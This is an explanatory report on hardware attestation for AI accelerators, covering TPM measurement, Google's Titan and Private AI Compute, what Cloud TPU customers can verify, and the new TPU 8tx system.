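# Hardware attestation on Google TPUs, AWS Trainium and Caliptra-based AI chips

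## What is hardware attestation, and what does an outsider need to check it?

In hardware attestation, a computer produces a signed statement of what hardware it is and which firmware and software it has started, so that someone elsewhere can check the statement before relying on the machine. A bank's server can use it to refuse a transaction with a machine in an unknown state. The owner of a machine-learning model can withhold the decryption key until the machine that will run the model passes the check. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes both uses. It sets out the remote attestation architecture of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind most internet standards, and gives the field a common vocabulary.

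Much of the published work on attesting AI accelerators, the chips used to train and run large models, concerns NVIDIA's GPUs. But a good deal of frontier training happens on Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and on Trainium, Amazon's chip for its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Google and Amazon each design their own chips, run the servers that contain them, and rent those servers out. Such a chip may report its state to its owner without giving anyone else evidence they can check.

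### How a machine attests

Attestation starts from a root of trust, the hardware and fixed code that everyone has to assume behaves correctly because nothing runs earlier that could check it. It typically includes a small program in read-only memory, which runs first when the power comes on. Before starting the next program, this first one computes a cryptographic hash of it, a fixed-length fingerprint (often 256 bits) that comes out completely different if even one bit of the program changes. A hash recorded this way is called a measurement. The next program then measures the one after it. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, the read-only memory measures the bootloader, which measures the operating system's kernel.

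The measuring has to come before the running. A malicious bootloader that got to run first could record an honest bootloader's hash in place of its own, so its measurement must already sit somewhere it can't touch. On many servers that place is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with its own keys and its own platform configuration registers (PCRs). Software cannot write a value of its choice into a PCR, as Osborn and Challener (2013) explain. It can only send the TPM a command to extend the register, and the TPM then computes

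PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)

where H is the hash function and || means writing one value after the other.

In a toy version of the formula, the register holds two digits and starts at 00, and H returns the remainder after dividing its input by 89. The firmware's measurement is 93 and the bootloader's is 58.

- Step 1: H(00 || 93) = 93 mod 89 = 04
- Step 2: H(04 || 58) = 458 mod 89 = 13

A verifier who expects this firmware followed by this bootloader expects the register to hold 13. The same two measurements in the opposite order give 19. If a tampered bootloader with measurement 71 starts instead, the register holds 26. The tampered bootloader now controls the machine, but it can't write 13 directly into the register and can only extend it again. In the toy example, extending with 83 restores the expected value, since 2683 mod 89 = 13, and 83 is easy to find by working backwards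 from the remainder. With a sound 256-bit hash, an attacker would need about 2^256 guesses to find a value that restores the expected result. This is why Arthur and Challener can state flatly in *Platform Configuration Registers*, a chapter of their handbook on the TPM, that nobody can remove a measurement once it is in.

To get this record out of the machine, the verifier (the party doing the checking) sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before. The TPM signs the nonce together with a hash of the chosen registers, using a private key that stays inside the TPM. The signed result is called a quote. The quote doesn't contain the register values, as the technical note *TPM2 Quote* points out. The machine sends those separately and unsigned, along with an event log that lists what it measured. The verifier replays the log through the extend formula, then checks that the result matches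 the stated register values and that the hash of those values matches the signed hash. The verifier doesn't have to trust the log, because an altered log would produce different register values.

The verifier also needs evidence that the signing key is held in a genuine chip. This comes from an endorsement, usually a certificate in which the manufacturer vouches for the key. Finally, the verifier needs reference values, the known-good measurements to compare with the ones it received.

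A nonce shows that the machine signed after the verifier sent it, but not that the measurements are recent. Birkholz and colleagues note that a machine may store values from boot time and sign them long afterwards. If a server booted cleanly in March and an intruder entered in April through a bug in a running program, the server can still produce a valid quote in May of its March boot. A matching hash identifies a program, but the verifier has to learn whether the program is any good in another way, for instance by reading its source code and building it.

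### Who does the checking

In the IETF's RATS (Remote ATtestation procedureS) scheme, the machine that produces evidence is the attester. The verifier appraises the evidence and issues a result. The relying party acts on that result, such as the bank that goes ahead with the transaction. An endorser vouches for the attester's key, and a reference value provider supplies the known-good measurements. One organisation can hold several of these roles. In NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, for example, the company is both endorser and reference value provider for its networking devices, which lets other people build their own verifiers.

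Birkholz and colleagues describe two arrangements. In the "passport" arrangement, the attester takes its evidence to a verifier, gets back a signed result, and shows that result to anyone who asks. In the "background check" arrangement, the relying party receives the evidence and forwards it to a verifier. Either way, the relying party needs to trust only the verifier's signature and can ignore the details of the device. This is convenient for a firm that checks its own laptops, but much less useful to an outsider deciding whether to believe a cloud operator when the verifier belongs to that operator.

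We therefore distinguish fleet-internal evidence from customer evidence. Fleet-internal evidence goes only to the operator's own systems, and only they check it. Google (2024) describes controls of this kind, which rely partly on its Titan security chips and keep a machine out of production if its boot software fails authentication. These controls protect customers, probably quite well, but give them no evidence to check. Customer evidence is evidence that a customer can obtain and check without asking the operator for a verdict. A line in a security white paper or a green tick on a dashboard doesn't qualify, even if it is accurate, because it is the operator's verdict.

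### The technologies that produce the evidence

A TPM covers the boot of the machine it belongs to, and clouds also offer virtual TPMs, such as AWS's NitroTPM. A TPM records what the host's software sends it and inspects nothing itself, so the firmware inside a card plugged into the host appears in the record only if a program on the host measured it.

The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) is a standard protocol that the card itself can use to prove its identity and report its measurements. According to slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference (2022), a challenge first establishes the device's identity, a further exchange then retrieves the measurements, and the two sides can set up an encrypted channel. SPDM became an international standard in February 2026 with ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026). A card's support for SPDM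 doesn't guarantee that an outsider can send the challenge, because on a cloud server the operator's software may well be the only software able to do so.

A confidential VM is a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts with keys that the hypervisor never holds. The hypervisor is the operator's software for dividing a server among customers. The processor also measures what the virtual machine loaded at launch. In Intel's version, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), the CPU first puts these measurements in a report protected by an authentication code. A separate protected program on the same machine then checks the code and turns the report into a signed quote for remote parties. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes these steps. The operator carries the messages between the steps but can't alter their contents without detection.

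### Four conditions

An IETF draft from March 2026, listed among the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, states what any verifier requires: fresh evidence, trusted endorsements and trusted reference values. Someone outside the operator who wants to check an AI chip needs these in their own hands, and needs the evidence to be about the right chip. That makes four conditions:

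1. **Access.** The outsider can obtain fresh evidence, signed over a nonce of their choosing.
2. **Root.** The signing key chains to a root that the outsider has grounds to trust.
3. **Reference values.** The known-good measurements are available to the outsider.
4. **Coverage.** The evidence covers the accelerator as well as the host.

Even when hardware supports attestation, a tenant may not be able to use it. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, observe that many rented accelerators give an ordinary tenant no access to the vendor's attestation. They instead fingerprint a GPU from inside the rented job by timing how long each part of the chip takes to reach each region of memory. At best, this can indicate that the chip is the same one as before and of the advertised class. It doesn't measure firmware, and it runs on CUDA, NVIDIA's programming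 platform.

The root condition depends on who the endorser is. Anyone who controls the process that puts keys into chips can in principle endorse a key that lives outside any chip and sign whatever they like with it. Birkholz and colleagues warn that a compromise at this stage lets attackers forge evidence. When a cloud company rents out NVIDIA GPUs, the endorser and the operator are different firms, so the operator would need NVIDIA's help or a breach of NVIDIA's process to forge evidence this way. One firm can hold both roles for a TPU in Google's cloud or a Trainium chip in Amazon's. The signature is still useful there against a rogue employee or an intruder, but it adds little protection against the firm itself unless someone else can vouch for how the keys got into the chips.

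An outsider needs reference values to interpret a measurement. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* of its attestation tools describes how one vendor supplies them. One service publishes signed "golden" measurements for the company's hardware and software, and another reports whether their certificate is still valid. A customer collects evidence from the GPU with a software kit and compares it with the golden values, either by sending it to NVIDIA's remote service or by running a verifier locally.

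### When the host passes and the accelerator is missing

Coverage is the easiest condition to overlook, because evidence can pass every cryptographic check and still fail to meet it. Host attestation is evidence about the server or virtual machine that the accelerators are attached to. Accelerator attestation is evidence about the AI chip's identity and firmware, signed by a key that belongs to that chip.

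On a server with NVIDIA's confidential-computing GPUs, a customer gets attestation for both the virtual machine and the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a remote party who checks a TDX quote for the virtual machine and a separate attestation report from the GPU. Intel's documentation describes two independent verifiers, Intel's own service for the host and NVIDIA's for the GPU.

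Now suppose the same server held accelerators that sign nothing. The customer can still send a nonce and get back a fresh TDX quote, so they have the access they need. The signature chains to Intel, so the root of trust is independent of the cloud operator. The customer built the virtual machine's image and can work out its expected measurement, and Intel can supply the values for its own components. All of these values would match even if the operator had loaded modified firmware onto all eight accelerators, because the quote contains no hash of that firmware. The customer therefore has strong evidence about the part of the machine that feeds data to the accelerators, but no evidence about the accelerators that do the training.

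Including each accelerator's reported firmware version in the virtual machine's quote would not prove which firmware the accelerator runs. The quote would accurately record the reported version, but the report would come from an unauthenticated device over a link that the operator controls. For this reason, Chantasantitam and colleagues treat the link between a GPU and a confidential VM as untrusted by default, and require the VM to obtain an attestation token from the GPU before relying on it.

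The general rule in RFC 9334 is that anyone judging a composite device must appraise every part of it. Its example is a large router made of many separate cards. One card may collect the evidence and pass it on, but each of the others still has to produce its own. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre hardware designs, required the same of individual chips when it launched Caliptra in 2022. Caliptra is an open-source block that designers build into a processor or accelerator so that the chip can derive its own signing keys and attest for itself.

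### Why this matters for AI

People who want to verify claims about how a developer trained a model have begun to build on attested GPUs. PAL\*M, for example, runs the training job inside a TDX virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100 attached. As the job reads each record from disk, the system adds that record to a running hash. The hash is designed to give the same result whatever order the records are read in, because training samples its data at random. The system also measures the resulting model, adds the GPU's attestation token, and covers everything with one TDX quote. In Chantasantitam and colleagues' tests, the overhead stayed below 11% for common operations. Their threat model assumes that the GPU hardware is trustworthy and excludes physical attacks.

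The performance loss from the underlying protection, confidential computing, also looks tolerable. Asad and Grunseid compared runs with it on and off, on one server with eight B200 GPUs, and found a loss of 10 to 13% for training and 1 to 3% for well-configured inference. They didn't measure traffic between servers, which a frontier training run depends on heavily.

None of this carries over automatically to other chips, because the design needs a token signed by the accelerator. Chantasantitam and colleagues say their framework extends to any confidential VM and any GPU with comparable protections, and there seems little reason to doubt it. But on a chip that doesn't give outsiders this token, the same software would produce a quote that covers only the host, as in the example above.

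Frontier developers do train on the other chips. Anthropic (2026) stated on 6 April 2026 that it trains and runs its Claude models on AWS Trainium, Google TPUs and NVIDIA GPUs, and matches each workload to the chip that suits it best. In a separate announcement about its agreement with Amazon, Anthropic said it uses over one million Trainium2 chips "to train and serve Claude". That figure combines training and serving, so it doesn't show how many chips a single training run uses. Chen and Patel (2026), in *Amazon’s Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King*, report that Anthropic uses Trainium2 and Trainium3 for production inference and for reinforcement-learning rollouts, the outputs a model generates during training for a grader to score. They add that Trainium was historically a weaker fit for research training, though Amazon is working hard to change that.

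Rollouts help shape a model, so a claim about its training has to account for them too. If a developer splits the work across three kinds of chip and outsiders can check only the GPUs, a method built on attested GPUs would leave them to take the developer's word for the work done on the other two. The method would cover none of the work for a model trained wholly on TPUs, which is how Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* describes Gemini 3 Pro.

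## What does Google's own fleet verify about a TPU machine?

Google checks its servers before giving them any work. The checks start from Titan, a small Google-designed security chip used in servers, network equipment and other data-centre hardware. Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* describes the chip as of January 2025, and two companion documents from May 2024 explain how the rest of the fleet uses it.

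### An identity from the factory

A Titan chip gets its identity at the factory, in a secure room with cameras and no people. A machine connects the new chip to another Titan chip, the Scribe, which runs the process. The new chip uses a public key in its read-only memory to check the provisioning firmware sent by the Scribe. That firmware takes a random number from the new chip's own generator and burns it into the chip's fuses. The chip derives every key it uses later from this number, and the Scribe has no access to it. The Scribe receives only a public key and signs a file containing that key, and the file goes into a registry at Google.

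When a server joins the production network, Google's systems look up its Titan's public key in the registry, so the signed file serves as an endorsement. Google also guards against the theft of a Scribe by keeping its signing key only in memory that is erased when the power goes off. These precautions make it hard for a thief or a dishonest factory worker to slip a fake chip into the fleet. They don't constrain Google, which owns the registry and describes no way for outsiders to consult it.

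### From power-on to a credential

Titan sits between a processor and the flash memory that holds the processor's boot firmware. When a server powers on, Titan holds the main CPU in reset and boots itself first. Its read-only code tests the chip's memory, checks the signature on Titan's own firmware, and mixes that firmware's identity into Titan's keys. Titan then reads the CPU's boot firmware, checks its signature, and lets the CPU start only if the check succeeds. Each layer then measures the next, from the boot firmware to the kernel or hypervisor and on to the programs above it.

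Unlike an ordinary TPM, then, Titan reads the first firmware for itself and can refuse to let the machine start.

A machine that has booted still can't do much. To exchange traffic with the rest of Google's network it needs a machine credential, which is a key pair with a certificate from Google's internal certificate authority. Google "seals" this credential, meaning that it encrypts the credential so that only a machine in the right state can use it:

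1. Google's automation system tells the credential system which software versions the machine ought to run.
2. The credential system asks the machine's Titan for an encryption key that Titan will use only if the machine has booted those versions.
3. The credential system checks that the key's policy matches the intended versions. If it does, the system issues the credential and encrypts it with the key.
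4. The machine stores the encrypted credential on disk. At each later boot, Titan decrypts it only if the measurements satisfy the policy.

In an example from Google Cloud's account of boot integrity, researchers find a vulnerability in kernel version A. Google ships version B, issues new credentials that can be decrypted only under version B, and revokes the old ones. A server still running version A can't decrypt the new credentials, so it gets no jobs or user data until it updates. Similarly, Titan firmware version 7 can obtain keys for version 7 and older versions, but not for version 8, so an attacker who rolls a Titan back to version 7 loses access to anything Google has sealed to version 8.

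Google Cloud calls this implicit attestation. When two machines connect, each checks that the other can use its credential, without checking the other's measurements. A usable credential implies that the machine booted as intended, because Titan would otherwise have withheld the credential. This inference is sound as long as Titan works and the policy was right.

Google also checks measurements explicitly. Many of its machines now contain several roots of trust, such as one for the main CPU and another for a network card. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* describes a signed policy for each machine, which lists every root of trust the machine should contain, along with each one's hardware identity, firmware version and expected measurements. Before a machine gets work, a verifier sends a nonce to each root of trust and compares the signed answers with the policy.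 If everything matches, the machine receives the user data and short-lived credentials for its task. Otherwise, the repair system gets an alert and tries to reinstall the machine's software. According to Google Cloud, most failures come from bugs in software rollouts.

This system seems well suited to keeping a tampered server away from customers' data. The whole process is internal to Google, which makes the root of trust, endorses its keys, writes the reference values, runs the verifier and acts on the result.

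### How much of this concerns the TPU?

Most of these steps concern the host, and a TPU is a separate chip attached to it. In the published walk-through, Titan checks a CPU's boot firmware, the sealed credential depends on the host's firmware and kernel, and the scheduler gives jobs to a host that has passed.

The same system could cover the TPU. Google Cloud says that Titan might sit beside "an accelerator for workloads such as machine learning", and would then check the accelerator's boot firmware just as it checks a CPU's. A machine's policy can list as many roots of trust as the machine contains, so it could include an entry for each TPU. In describing Titanium, its wider hardware architecture, Google names TPUs among the chips whose firmware Caliptra helps to make trustworthy. It adds that "trusted peripherals" attest their identity and code to its control plane.

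But none of these documents names a TPU generation that contains such a root of trust, or a piece of TPU firmware that Google measures. Google may well measure all of the firmware, but an outsider can't tell from the documents. For the TPU 8tx, TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that the AMD-based host checks each accelerator's identity and security configuration before granting access to protected memory.

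### A phone's request, hop by hop

The best-documented case of attestation around a TPU is Private AI Compute, a consumer service that Google introduced in November 2025. It lets features on a phone use Gemini models in Google's data centres. Google aims to ensure that nobody but the user can see the data, not even Google. Google's technical brief *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says the company extended its Titanium security architecture to TPU hardware for this purpose, starting with Trillium, the sixth TPU generation.

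The brief calls the result a "hardened TPU platform" and the underlying TPU hardware the Titanium Intelligence Enclave. Google describes the platform's properties as "comparable to a typical TEE", or trusted execution environment, the general term for a protected area such as a confidential VM. Only attested workloads run on the platform, and nobody can open a command line on a node. The brief doesn't explain what keys, if any, the TPU chip itself holds, or what the chip signs.

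Attestation in Google's fleet depends on two internal services. Borg Prime, the central orchestrator for every task on Google's network, also acts as the verifier. Keystore holds cryptographic keys and uses them on behalf of authorized servers. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), a review that Google commissioned from the security firm NCC Group, gives the fullest account of how the two services work.

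1. The phone first shows that it is a genuine device. It sends a Google server a certificate chain that starts from a key its manufacturer installed. The server checks the chain and signs a token in blinded form, so that Google can't recognise the token when it turns up later. A relay run by Cloudflare or Fastly checks the token and forwards the phone's traffic without its network address.
2. The phone opens an encrypted session with the front end, a server inside a confidential VM that uses AMD's SEV-SNP, AMD's counterpart to Intel's TDX. The front end checks the phone's attestation. Borg Prime checks the front end's evidence and gives it a signed token that soon expires. The front end shows this token to Keystore, which holds the private half of the service's long-lived key and carries out the decryption. The phone has the public half built in, and confirms only that the server can use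 the private half.
3. The front end forwards the request to an orchestration server, also in an SEV-SNP virtual machine, which chooses a TPU node. Each server made its own key pair at start-up and obtained a token for it from Borg Prime. The two servers check each other's tokens, and neither checks the other's raw evidence.
4. The orchestration server opens an encrypted channel to the model server on the hardened TPU platform. Both ends again rely on credentials from Google. The TPU node gets its credential only after Google's internal service has compared its attestation, which is rooted in Titan, with what Google calls "internal reference values".
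5. The model's answer goes back through the orchestration server to a group of safety filters, which run in confidential VMs of their own, and then to the phone.

The phone therefore never receives evidence from the TPU. It can confirm only that some server can use a certain key, and for everything else it relies on Google's rules about who may use that key. Google says the phone and the front end attest to each other, and calls the trust in the servers further back "transitive". In Anderson and colleagues' more detailed account, though, even the front end's attestation report goes to Borg Prime, and the phone relies on the key.

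If an engineer at Google replaces the model server on one TPU node with a version that copies every prompt to a disk, the new version's measurement won't match the reference value. The node then gets no credential, and the orchestration server won't connect to it. This protects the user without any action by the phone. But if Google itself adds the copying version to its list of approved values, every check passes, every token is genuine, and the phone receives the same public key as before. The phone's user has no access to the evidence, which is the first of the four conditions for an outside check.

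### What the public ledger adds

Before a new version of the service's software handles any traffic, Google publishes the version's hash, or digest, in a public ledger, which gives outsiders a record to hold Google to.

The ledger commits Google to the hash of each program it runs. Google can't give an auditor in June a cleaned-up version of the program that ran in March, because that version would have a different hash. If phones refused to connect to any server whose measurement was missing from such a ledger, a malicious program would have to leave a permanent public record before it could access anyone's data.

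But a hash is little use to an outsider without the program itself, and *OpenPcc* (2026), a research paper that compares private AI services and proposes an open one, reports that as of June 2026 Google had published neither binaries nor source code for the service. The ledger also lists what Google has approved, not what a given TPU node is running. Connecting the two takes attestation evidence from the node. Anderson and colleagues found that an auditor needed access to Google's internal systems to do this, so "only Google, and external auditors granted access by Google" could tell whether someone had compromised a component. The ledger also seems to leave out the TPU's firmware, since Google describes the entries as digests of application binaries.

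Anderson and colleagues also found problems in the procedure for checking the ledger, which Google was still developing. The instructions didn't explain how to recognise a legitimate signing key, so an auditor who followed them would have accepted an attacker's key as readily as Google's. It was also unclear whether the ledger tracked every configuration package that could affect security. A smaller flaw was in the label for each set of signing keys, which is a hash of three pieces of text joined by spaces. The pieces could themselves contain spaces, so "alice bob" followed by "charlie" gives the same label as "alice" followed by "bob charlie". The reviewers thought this flaw had minimal practical effect.

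### What NCC Group examined

Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the review, starting in spring 2025. They spent 21 days on the architecture and 20 on the cryptography of the attested sessions. They spent another 44 on the front end's source code, the relay, the ledger, crash handling and the limits on outgoing traffic. The last 15 went to the public report.

The architecture review included the TPU platform. The detailed work that followed looked at software around the TPU, and its list of components doesn't include the TPU's hardware or firmware. Google and NCC Group excluded the SEV-SNP platform and the phone apps entirely. The review is therefore good evidence of how the parts of the system fit together, but much weaker evidence that AMD's or Google's hardware does what the design assumes.

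The reviewers reported eleven findings and rated three as medium severity, four as low and four as informational. Two of the medium findings would let an attacker exhaust a program's memory with a flood of messages or attestation data. The third was that someone inside Google who could watch both the server that issues tokens and the server that handles requests might use timing to match a phone to its request, especially if few other people were using the service at that moment. Google replied that the volume of traffic makes such matching difficult.

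The reviewers also noted a smaller issue in the open-source library that sets up the sessions. Its function for checking whether a session belongs to the attested machine would report success even if no attestation had succeeded. They said this shouldn't happen in normal use, but called the function fragile and suggested making it fail in that case.

The team depended on Google's help for some conclusions. It lacked permission to inspect the crash-reporting systems, so Google staff shared a screen and crashed the three programs that handle user data to show that no copy of their memory appeared. The team couldn't feasibly confirm Google's statement that only those three programs see raw user data. It reviewed more than 370 connections to other internal services, but only lightly.

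Anderson and colleagues concluded that Google had robustly limited the risk of exposing user data "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". Data can leak only if Borg Prime, Keystore or the TPU hardware allows it, and separate internal procedures guard each of them against a single rogue insider. Google as a whole could bypass those procedures, for example by having Borg Prime issue fraudulent tokens to a modified front end that copies the data elsewhere.

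### Does Google have to have this power?

The reviewers argue that the user has to trust the chip's maker, in this case Google. An AI chip has to work on unencrypted data, so its designer can build in a hidden channel that copies the data out. In theory, two cryptographic methods could prevent this. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on data without decrypting it, and multi-party computation divides a task among independent companies so that none of them sees the whole input. Both can handle simple tasks, such as producing a digital signature, but modern AI inference takes millions to billions of times more computation.

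This seems right about the chip, but the leak that Anderson and colleagues describe as the practical one goes through Borg Prime, which is software. Google would have to design a back door into the silicon before manufacturing it, and couldn't remove it afterwards if someone examined the chip under a microscope. Issuing a fraudulent token is easier to target, since Google could do it for one server on one afternoon. The ability to add a back door comes with making the chip, but Google could give up much of its ability to issue fraudulent tokens by publishing everything that Borg Prime approves and having phones reject anything else.

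Google has already given up a similar power elsewhere in the same system. Outside companies run the relays, so even if all of Google worked together, it couldn't tell which network address a request came from without help from Cloudflare or Fastly, although the timing attack might still reveal some users' addresses.

Apple has gone further in Google's own data centres. In 2026 it began running some of its private AI service on Google Cloud, using NVIDIA GPUs, Intel CPUs with TDX, and Titan, according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, Apple bases the software attestation on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. It keeps an append-only ledger of the Google hardware in the service and says it will publish all the binaries. According to Google Cloud, the two companies also built an open-source software stack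 for the host so that outsiders can inspect it.

Apple was still phasing in these protections when it announced them, and the accelerators are NVIDIA's. A TPU has no second vendor to vouch for the accelerator in the same way. Still, the arrangement shows that operating the machines doesn't by itself oblige a company to be the only one vouching for them. *OpenPcc* makes the same complaint about Private AI Compute, that one company runs both the service and the hardware root of trust. (Oddly, the paper's own comparison table gives Google full marks for separating the two.)

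All of this concerns confidentiality. A claim about what a machine computed depends instead on integrity, meaning that the machine ran the computation it was supposed to run, and the argument is much weaker there. A leak needn't change the output, since a TPU could summarise a message correctly and also send a copy to a third party. But running a different calculation usually will change it, and anyone with the same program, model weights and inputs can check by repeating the calculation on another company's chips and comparing the results.

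A checker doesn't have to repeat the whole job. Suppose 1% of the steps in a long job are wrong, and the checker repeats 300 steps chosen at random. The chance of missing every bad step is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the checker catches the problem about 95% of the time. If only one step in 100,000 is wrong, the same effort catches it about 0.3% of the time. Sampling is therefore good at exposing a job that was largely different from the one described, but poor at finding a single planted change. Different chips also round their arithmetic differently, so the checker has to allow some tolerance, and a small enough change could go undetected.

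The checker also needs the weights, the program and the data, which Google doesn't hand out for Gemini. Google could give them to an inspector it trusted, but the inspector's machines would then hold Google's secrets, and the confidentiality argument would apply to those machines instead. This is a real obstacle, but Google and an inspector could negotiate over it, unlike a chip's need for access to the data it processes.

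The reviewers' argument does hold for the attestation's integrity, since Google endorses its own chips' keys and could forge their evidence. Repeating the calculation won't expose a forgery, because a correct calculation gives much the same answer wherever it runs. So an outsider still has to trust Google about which chip did the work and which firmware it ran.

### Has the promised inspection arrived?

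In November 2025 Google said a future release would let outside experts inspect attestation evidence from both the client and the server. They could confirm that the evidence included only binaries endorsed by Google for the service and open to third-party examination. This would address the main gap in the original design, at least for software.

Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory*, published on 23 September 2026, describes a plan to let the service remember a user's context across sessions and devices. Previously, the service forgot everything at the end of each task. Google plans to keep the context in an encrypted store whose keys only the user's devices hold. To answer a request, a secure enclave in the cloud will briefly decrypt the stored data, then encrypt it again. This makes attestation more important, because a compromised enclave could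 expose a long history rather than only the current request.

*Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google released three other things with the plan: a new version of the technical brief, the findings of an independent audit, and a public log of the service's server software, which is designed to be tamper-proof. Google also invited privacy researchers to examine the verification protocols. Phones and other devices "will be able to" verify that the server software is authentic and unaltered before they send personal data.

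If that check works as described, it will be clearly better than having the phone only recognise a key. But by this account, it was still to come in late September. Pogorelec doesn't say whether the check will cover the TPU node or only the front end, and mentions no outside expert who has inspected attestation evidence from either.

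## What can a Google Cloud customer verify about a TPU?

A Google Cloud customer has more access than a phone user of Private AI Compute. Customers who rent Cloud TPUs get administrator access to a virtual machine with the chips attached, and they choose the software that sends work to the chips. From inside the virtual machine, they can collect signed evidence of how it booted, but Google documents nothing comparable for the TPU itself. A new system called TPU 8tx may change this, though customers can't use it yet.

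### What an ordinary TPU machine can show

Google's virtual machines offer two boot protections, Secure Boot and a virtual TPM (vTPM). Secure Boot checks the signature on each piece of boot software and blocks anything without an accepted one. The vTPM uses its PCRs to record what booted and can sign that record, but it doesn't block anything. According to Google Cloud's *Modifying Shielded VM options on a VM instance*, Secure Boot is off by default because unsigned drivers and other low-level software might not work with it, though Google recommends turning it on where possible. The vTPM is on unless the customer disables it. That document covers Google's virtual machines in general, but Google's command-line tool also has an option to turn on Secure Boot when creating a TPU machine.

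If a machine has a vTPM, the customer can request a quote by sending a nonce, then check it by replaying the event log against the signed registers. The vTPM signs the quote with its own key, which Google's certificate authority certifies. But the vTPM is a program rather than a chip, and Google both writes it and runs it underneath the customer's machine.

The quote is still good evidence that nobody other than Google has tampered with the boot software. If an intruder swaps the kernel and the machine reboots, the registers change, and the intruder can't get the vTPM to sign the old values. Google could sign any values it liked, but it wouldn't need to forge a quote to spy on or tamper with an ordinary virtual machine, because the hypervisor can read and alter the machine's memory after an unmodified boot.

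A standard quote contains nothing about the TPU, including its firmware. The quote's registers cover the machine's virtual firmware, its bootloader and kernel, and settings such as whether Secure Boot was on.

A customer can, however, add libtpu and a training script to the record. Programs reach the TPU through libtpu, a Google library inside the virtual machine that compiles a model into TPU instructions and passes them to the chip. Linux can hash files before using them and extend a register with each hash, so a quote could cover both the library and the script. If an AI lab does this to convince an auditor that it ran a particular script, and the auditor trusts Google, the quote shows that this script and this compiler were loaded in the virtual machine. This helps the auditor because a lab that wanted to misdescribe a training run would more likely change the script or the data than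 the TPU's firmware.

The lab's staff could still log in and type other commands by hand. Those commands would reach the chips through the same library, but Linux would not hash them because they were never in a file. To rule that out, the auditor would want a system image that allows no logins, with the image's measurement included in the quote. Even then, the evidence would not cover anything that happens after libtpu passes its instructions to the TPU.

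### Confidential VMs, for GPUs only

A confidential VM would deal with part of this problem, because the processor would keep Google's hypervisor out of the VM's memory and, on some machine types, the signature on the evidence would chain to Intel or AMD. But Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* (read on 6 December 2026, in a copy dated 21 August) states, "You can't attach TPUs to Confidential VM instances." TechRadar described the same restriction on 15 November, six days after Google announced 8tx.

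Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU* lists NVIDIA GPUs that customers can attach to Confidential VMs. H100 GPUs are available on hosts with Intel TDX, and RTX PRO 6000 GPUs are in preview on hosts with AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV). The only supported H100 configuration has a single GPU, and Google Cloud doesn't support joining confidential GPU machines into clusters. A customer could fine-tune a modest model on one of these machines with attestation evidence from both the CPU and the GPU, but couldn't train a frontier model.

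GPU attestation evidence also has weaknesses. CENSUS's *challenging the boundaries of cc*, a security evaluation of confidential GPUs in the cloud, found that the core attestation steps worked as expected, but they relied on firmware trust anchors that outsiders couldn't independently verify, and the way quotes are signed concentrated trust in the vendors. Offering the same attestation for TPUs as for GPUs would be a big improvement, but it would leave these problems unsolved.

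Google also runs a service that checks evidence on the customer's behalf. Google Cloud says the service returns the result as an OpenID Connect token, a signed message in a format that many login systems already accept. A program running on Google Cloud can show the token to AWS, for example, and AWS can then release data or a key to the program. This is the passport arrangement, with Google as the verifier. It suits two companies that both trust Google and want to pool their data, but someone who wants to check on Google itself needs the underlying evidence.

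### TPU 8tx

On 9 November 2026, Google announced TPU 8tx, which AMD calls the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing. Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* lists it as using the same silicon as TPU 8t, the large-scale training chip that Google introduced in April. The main changes are outside the chip. The 8tx hosts use 5th Gen AMD EPYC processors, code-named Turin, instead of the 8t's Axion, Google's own Arm-based processor. The 8tx also connects its TPUs through Boardfly, the lower-latency network from Google's inference chip, TPU 8i.

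Google hasn't said directly why it chose AMD over Axion. TechRadar suggests that all of Google's experience with confidential computing is on AMD and Intel processors. None of the Confidential VM types in Google's documentation uses Axion. AMD's SEV already protects several Google Cloud services, and Google's security staff have reviewed the firmware of AMD's security processor in depth. That experience seems a plausible reason to choose AMD for a product sold on trust.

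The TPU 8t and 8tx use the same silicon, so every 8t may already have the feature that lets an 8tx accelerator prove its identity to its host. Google could have left the feature switched off in the 8t, or added the keys only to chips meant for 8tx. But if the feature is there, an outsider trying to learn which chips trained a large model might not have to wait for a new generation of TPU.

Google is aiming 8tx mainly at inference. *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family* (Dotson, 2026) describes the intended buyers as regulated businesses and governments that want to run frontier or proprietary models alongside their most sensitive data. *Google Taps Fifth-Generation AMD EPYC CPUs for Its Confidential TPU 8tx System* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that 8tx also supports smaller-scale training. According to *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI* (Gibson, 2026),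 AMD also mentions fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Some post-training could therefore run on 8tx. Google built the ordinary 8t for large-scale pre-training and has not announced a confidential mode for it.

The launch date is unclear. AMD says its processors are "now powering" the system's hosts, but Tom's Hardware lists 8tx as coming soon, without prices or shipping dates. *Google unveils two new specialised AI chips* (Kitson, 2026) cites Bloomberg for a 2027 launch. For now, customers have to rely on announcements because they can't collect any evidence themselves.

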